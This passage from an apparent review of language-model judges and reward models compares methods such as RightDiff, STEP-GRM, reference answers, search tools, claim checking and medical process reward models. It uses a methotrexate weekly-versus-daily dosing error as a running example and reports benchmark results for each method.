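The length results are also weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. They used several reward models to choose preference pairs, trained a language model on each set with DPO, and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval. With RightDiff, the win rate was 47.1% before correcting for length and 42.5% after. With an older Skywork model, it was 44.8% before and 41.5% after. RightDiff had the best corrected score, but by only 1 point, and the correction lowered its score more (4.6 points against 3.3).

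### Checking each criterion separately

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, a companion paper by the same lead author, addresses unsupported reasons differently. In its method, STEP-GRM, the judge also writes criteria, a verdict on each, and a final choice. During training, a separate model receives the prompt, both answers and one criterion, and picks the better answer on that criterion alone. The judge earns reward when its verdict matches the separate model's. A judge that names answer A the winner on every criterion because it already favors A therefore loses reward wherever the separate model disagrees. STEP-GRM also uses high-quality reference criteria to guide what the judge writes.

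| Training | Correct final choice | Correct verdicts on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Final choice only | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 65.8% |

In STEP-GRM, as in RightDiff, rewarding only the outcome improved the choices but made the reasons worse. STEP-GRM's 8B model scored 75.7% on RM-Bench, slightly below RightDiff, but its average over RM-Bench and RewardBench was slightly higher (81.5% against 81.1%). The two papers therefore give little reason to prefer one kind of supervision over the other.

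Training the separate model for its narrow job mattered more than its size. A trained version with 4 billion parameters produced a better judge than an untrained one with 32 billion. But the trained version learned from verdicts written by a larger language model, so it can repeat that model's factual mistakes. Both papers also used language models to turn the human feedback into reference reasons, so their measures of good reasoning are less independent than they look.

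### The methotrexate pair in four stages

For the weekly and daily answers, a judge like RightDiff might write:

| Stage | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Differences | "Once weekly" against "once daily"; material, because it changes the dose |
| Criteria | Gives the correct dosing frequency for rheumatoid arthritis |
| Verdict on the criterion | The weekly answer wins |
| Final choice | The weekly answer |

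The outcome depends on the third row. The criterion can't state the correct schedule, because RightDiff's instructions forbid criteria that name the correct answer. At the third stage, the instructions for writing the training examples also tell the model not to add facts missing from the answers and not to work out the correct answer itself. Neither methotrexate answer contains any evidence about which schedule is right, so a model that followed those instructions strictly would have to declare a tie.

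The last stage then requires a choice. Chen and colleagues discarded training examples with the wrong final choice, but this filter keeps correct guesses. If the larger model guessed on 100 pairs like this one, about 50 examples would remain, each with an explanation for a choice made by chance.

Listing differences can therefore help a judge that would have overlooked "daily", and ranking factual accuracy first among the criteria can help one that would have penalised the error too little. A judge that has never learned the schedule gains almost nothing. Ordinary file-comparison software could also find the changed word.

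### Giving the judge a trusted answer

The simplest way to supply the missing fact is to give the judge a reference answer, which helped GPT-4-Turbo catch more errors in the FBI study. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 755 questions about solar cells whose answers could be computed from a database. Judges graded 4,530 responses one at a time, with the computed answer, retrieved material such as passages from papers, or nothing extra.

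| Judge | Extra material | Agreement with the computed result | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 88.4% | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 30.1% | 40.9% |
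| Qwen3-14B | None | 55.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% |

20.4% of the answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would agree 79.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed 84.9% of the time, only 5.3 percentage points more.

The retrieved passages helped so little because many questions asked for a median, a count or a trend across many papers, which eight passages can't provide. But one sentence from the right drug label can answer a dosing question. The result is a reason for caution about using retrieval for broad questions, not evidence that it would fail for methotrexate.

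In one comparison, the quality of the reference mattered more than the strength of the judge. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that judges struggle to grade questions they can't answer themselves. A small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with people more closely when given good human-written references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) also reports that judges give low scores to correct answers that a reference leaves out.

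A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by those references. With plausible replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. The drop almost vanished when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given. More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

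A judge that overrules a mistaken reference could prevent harm. But if a regulator changes a recommended dose, the same judge could reject the new dose in favour of the one it learned in training.

### Letting the judge search

Nobody can write a reference for every question, so another option is to let the judge look things up. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search for evidence before choosing between two long answers. The model earned credit for using suitable search tools only when its final verdict was also correct.

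Prompting GPT-4o to use tools raised its accuracy on medical questions from 44.0% to 53.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 51.1% to 58.0%. The trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.0%. RM-R1, which has no search tools, reached 65.0% after further training on the same data, so the training pairs alone don't explain the 91.0%.

However, the labels make the 91.0% hard to interpret. A language model wrote one answer with a source document and the other without it, and Hu and colleagues labelled the first as better, though an answer written without the document can still be correct. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer labelled better only 36.0% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the labels may partly reflect something other than accuracy. The pairs also differ in far more than one detail.

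### Checking claims

A judge can also check an answer's claims one by one against evidence, as in Farrow and colleagues' experiment, but false alarms become more likely as answers get longer. If the judge has a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, independently of the others, an answer with 20 true claims has a 46% chance of at least one false flag.

The scoring rule also matters. If the reward is the share of true claims, an answer with nine true claims and one false claim that recommends a fatal dose scores 0.9. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead scores an answer 0 if any part of it contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. Its checker reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which made training two to four times faster.

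In their comparison on long answers, the share of false claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 51.7% with a reward based on the share of true claims. The all-or-nothing reward also harmed general chat quality less. AlpacaEval scores fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the other reward.

This reward has two weaknesses when the error is a wrong dose. An answer with the wrong dose also gets a 1 when the retrieved documents don't mention the dose, because the checker finds no contradiction. And a wrong publication date lowers the reward as much as a fatal dose does, so the reward still doesn't reflect how severe an error is.

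### Checking steps

Process reward models score each step of an answer separately, so good steps can't hide a bad one. Most research on them is about mathematics, where a checker can often judge a step by logic alone. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that when a model also looks things up, the checker has to test both the logic and whether the retrieved passages support the step.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a medical test with 6,500 questions. Each has a correct chain of reasoning and a copy with inserted errors, and 86 physicians helped check the material. The main score averages how well a model identifies wrong steps and how well it identifies correct ones. GPT-5.4 was the best prompted judge, at 75.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on similar examples reached 86.6%.

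The trained model actually caught slightly fewer of the wrong steps (75.7% against 79.0%). Its advantage was fewer false alarms, and it flagged a step in only 2.0% of the fully correct chains. Its detection rate depended heavily on the type of error:

| Inserted error | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| Replaced medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite step | 53.4% |

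Changing "weekly" to "daily" could count as a replaced fact, and the model missed about a third of those. The 97.5% for numbers may be partly because other text in the question or reasoning conflicts with the altered value. The low rates for missing steps fit the earlier results on omissions, since a checker that labels each step can't label a missing one.

Medical training data made a clear difference. In a separate comparison, the best maths-trained checker caught only 31.7% of the wrong steps. Including examples with missing safety checks raised detection of those errors by 20.2 points, but it also raised false alarms on correct chains by 1.6 points. Physician review raised overall detection by 6.6 points and cut false alarms from 5.6% to 2.1%. All of the errors were inserted, though, so the model might do worse on natural ones.

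### When there is only one answer

RightDiff compares two answers, but a chatbot user usually gets only one. Chen and colleagues tested it only on pairs and left grading single answers to future work.

Asking the chatbot for a second answer partly solves the problem. If one answer has "weekly" and the other "daily", the disagreement shows where to look. But a chatbot that has learned the wrong schedule may write "daily" both times, and the list of differences would then omit the error. If it writes "daily" and "nightly", RightDiff has to choose a winner even though both are dangerous, so winning the comparison doesn't show that an answer is safe.

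Comparing drafts also takes more compute during training. An ordinary reward model produces eight scores for eight drafts, but comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders.

To assess a single answer, the judge needs an outside source to check it against, such as a drug label or a trusted reference. A process reward model can work without one, but only where its training covers the facts. People can also supply the missing knowledge. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which pharmacists reviewed 91 prescribing-error scenarios with and without a language model's help. According to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists and the model together caught significantly more medication errors than either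 did alone.
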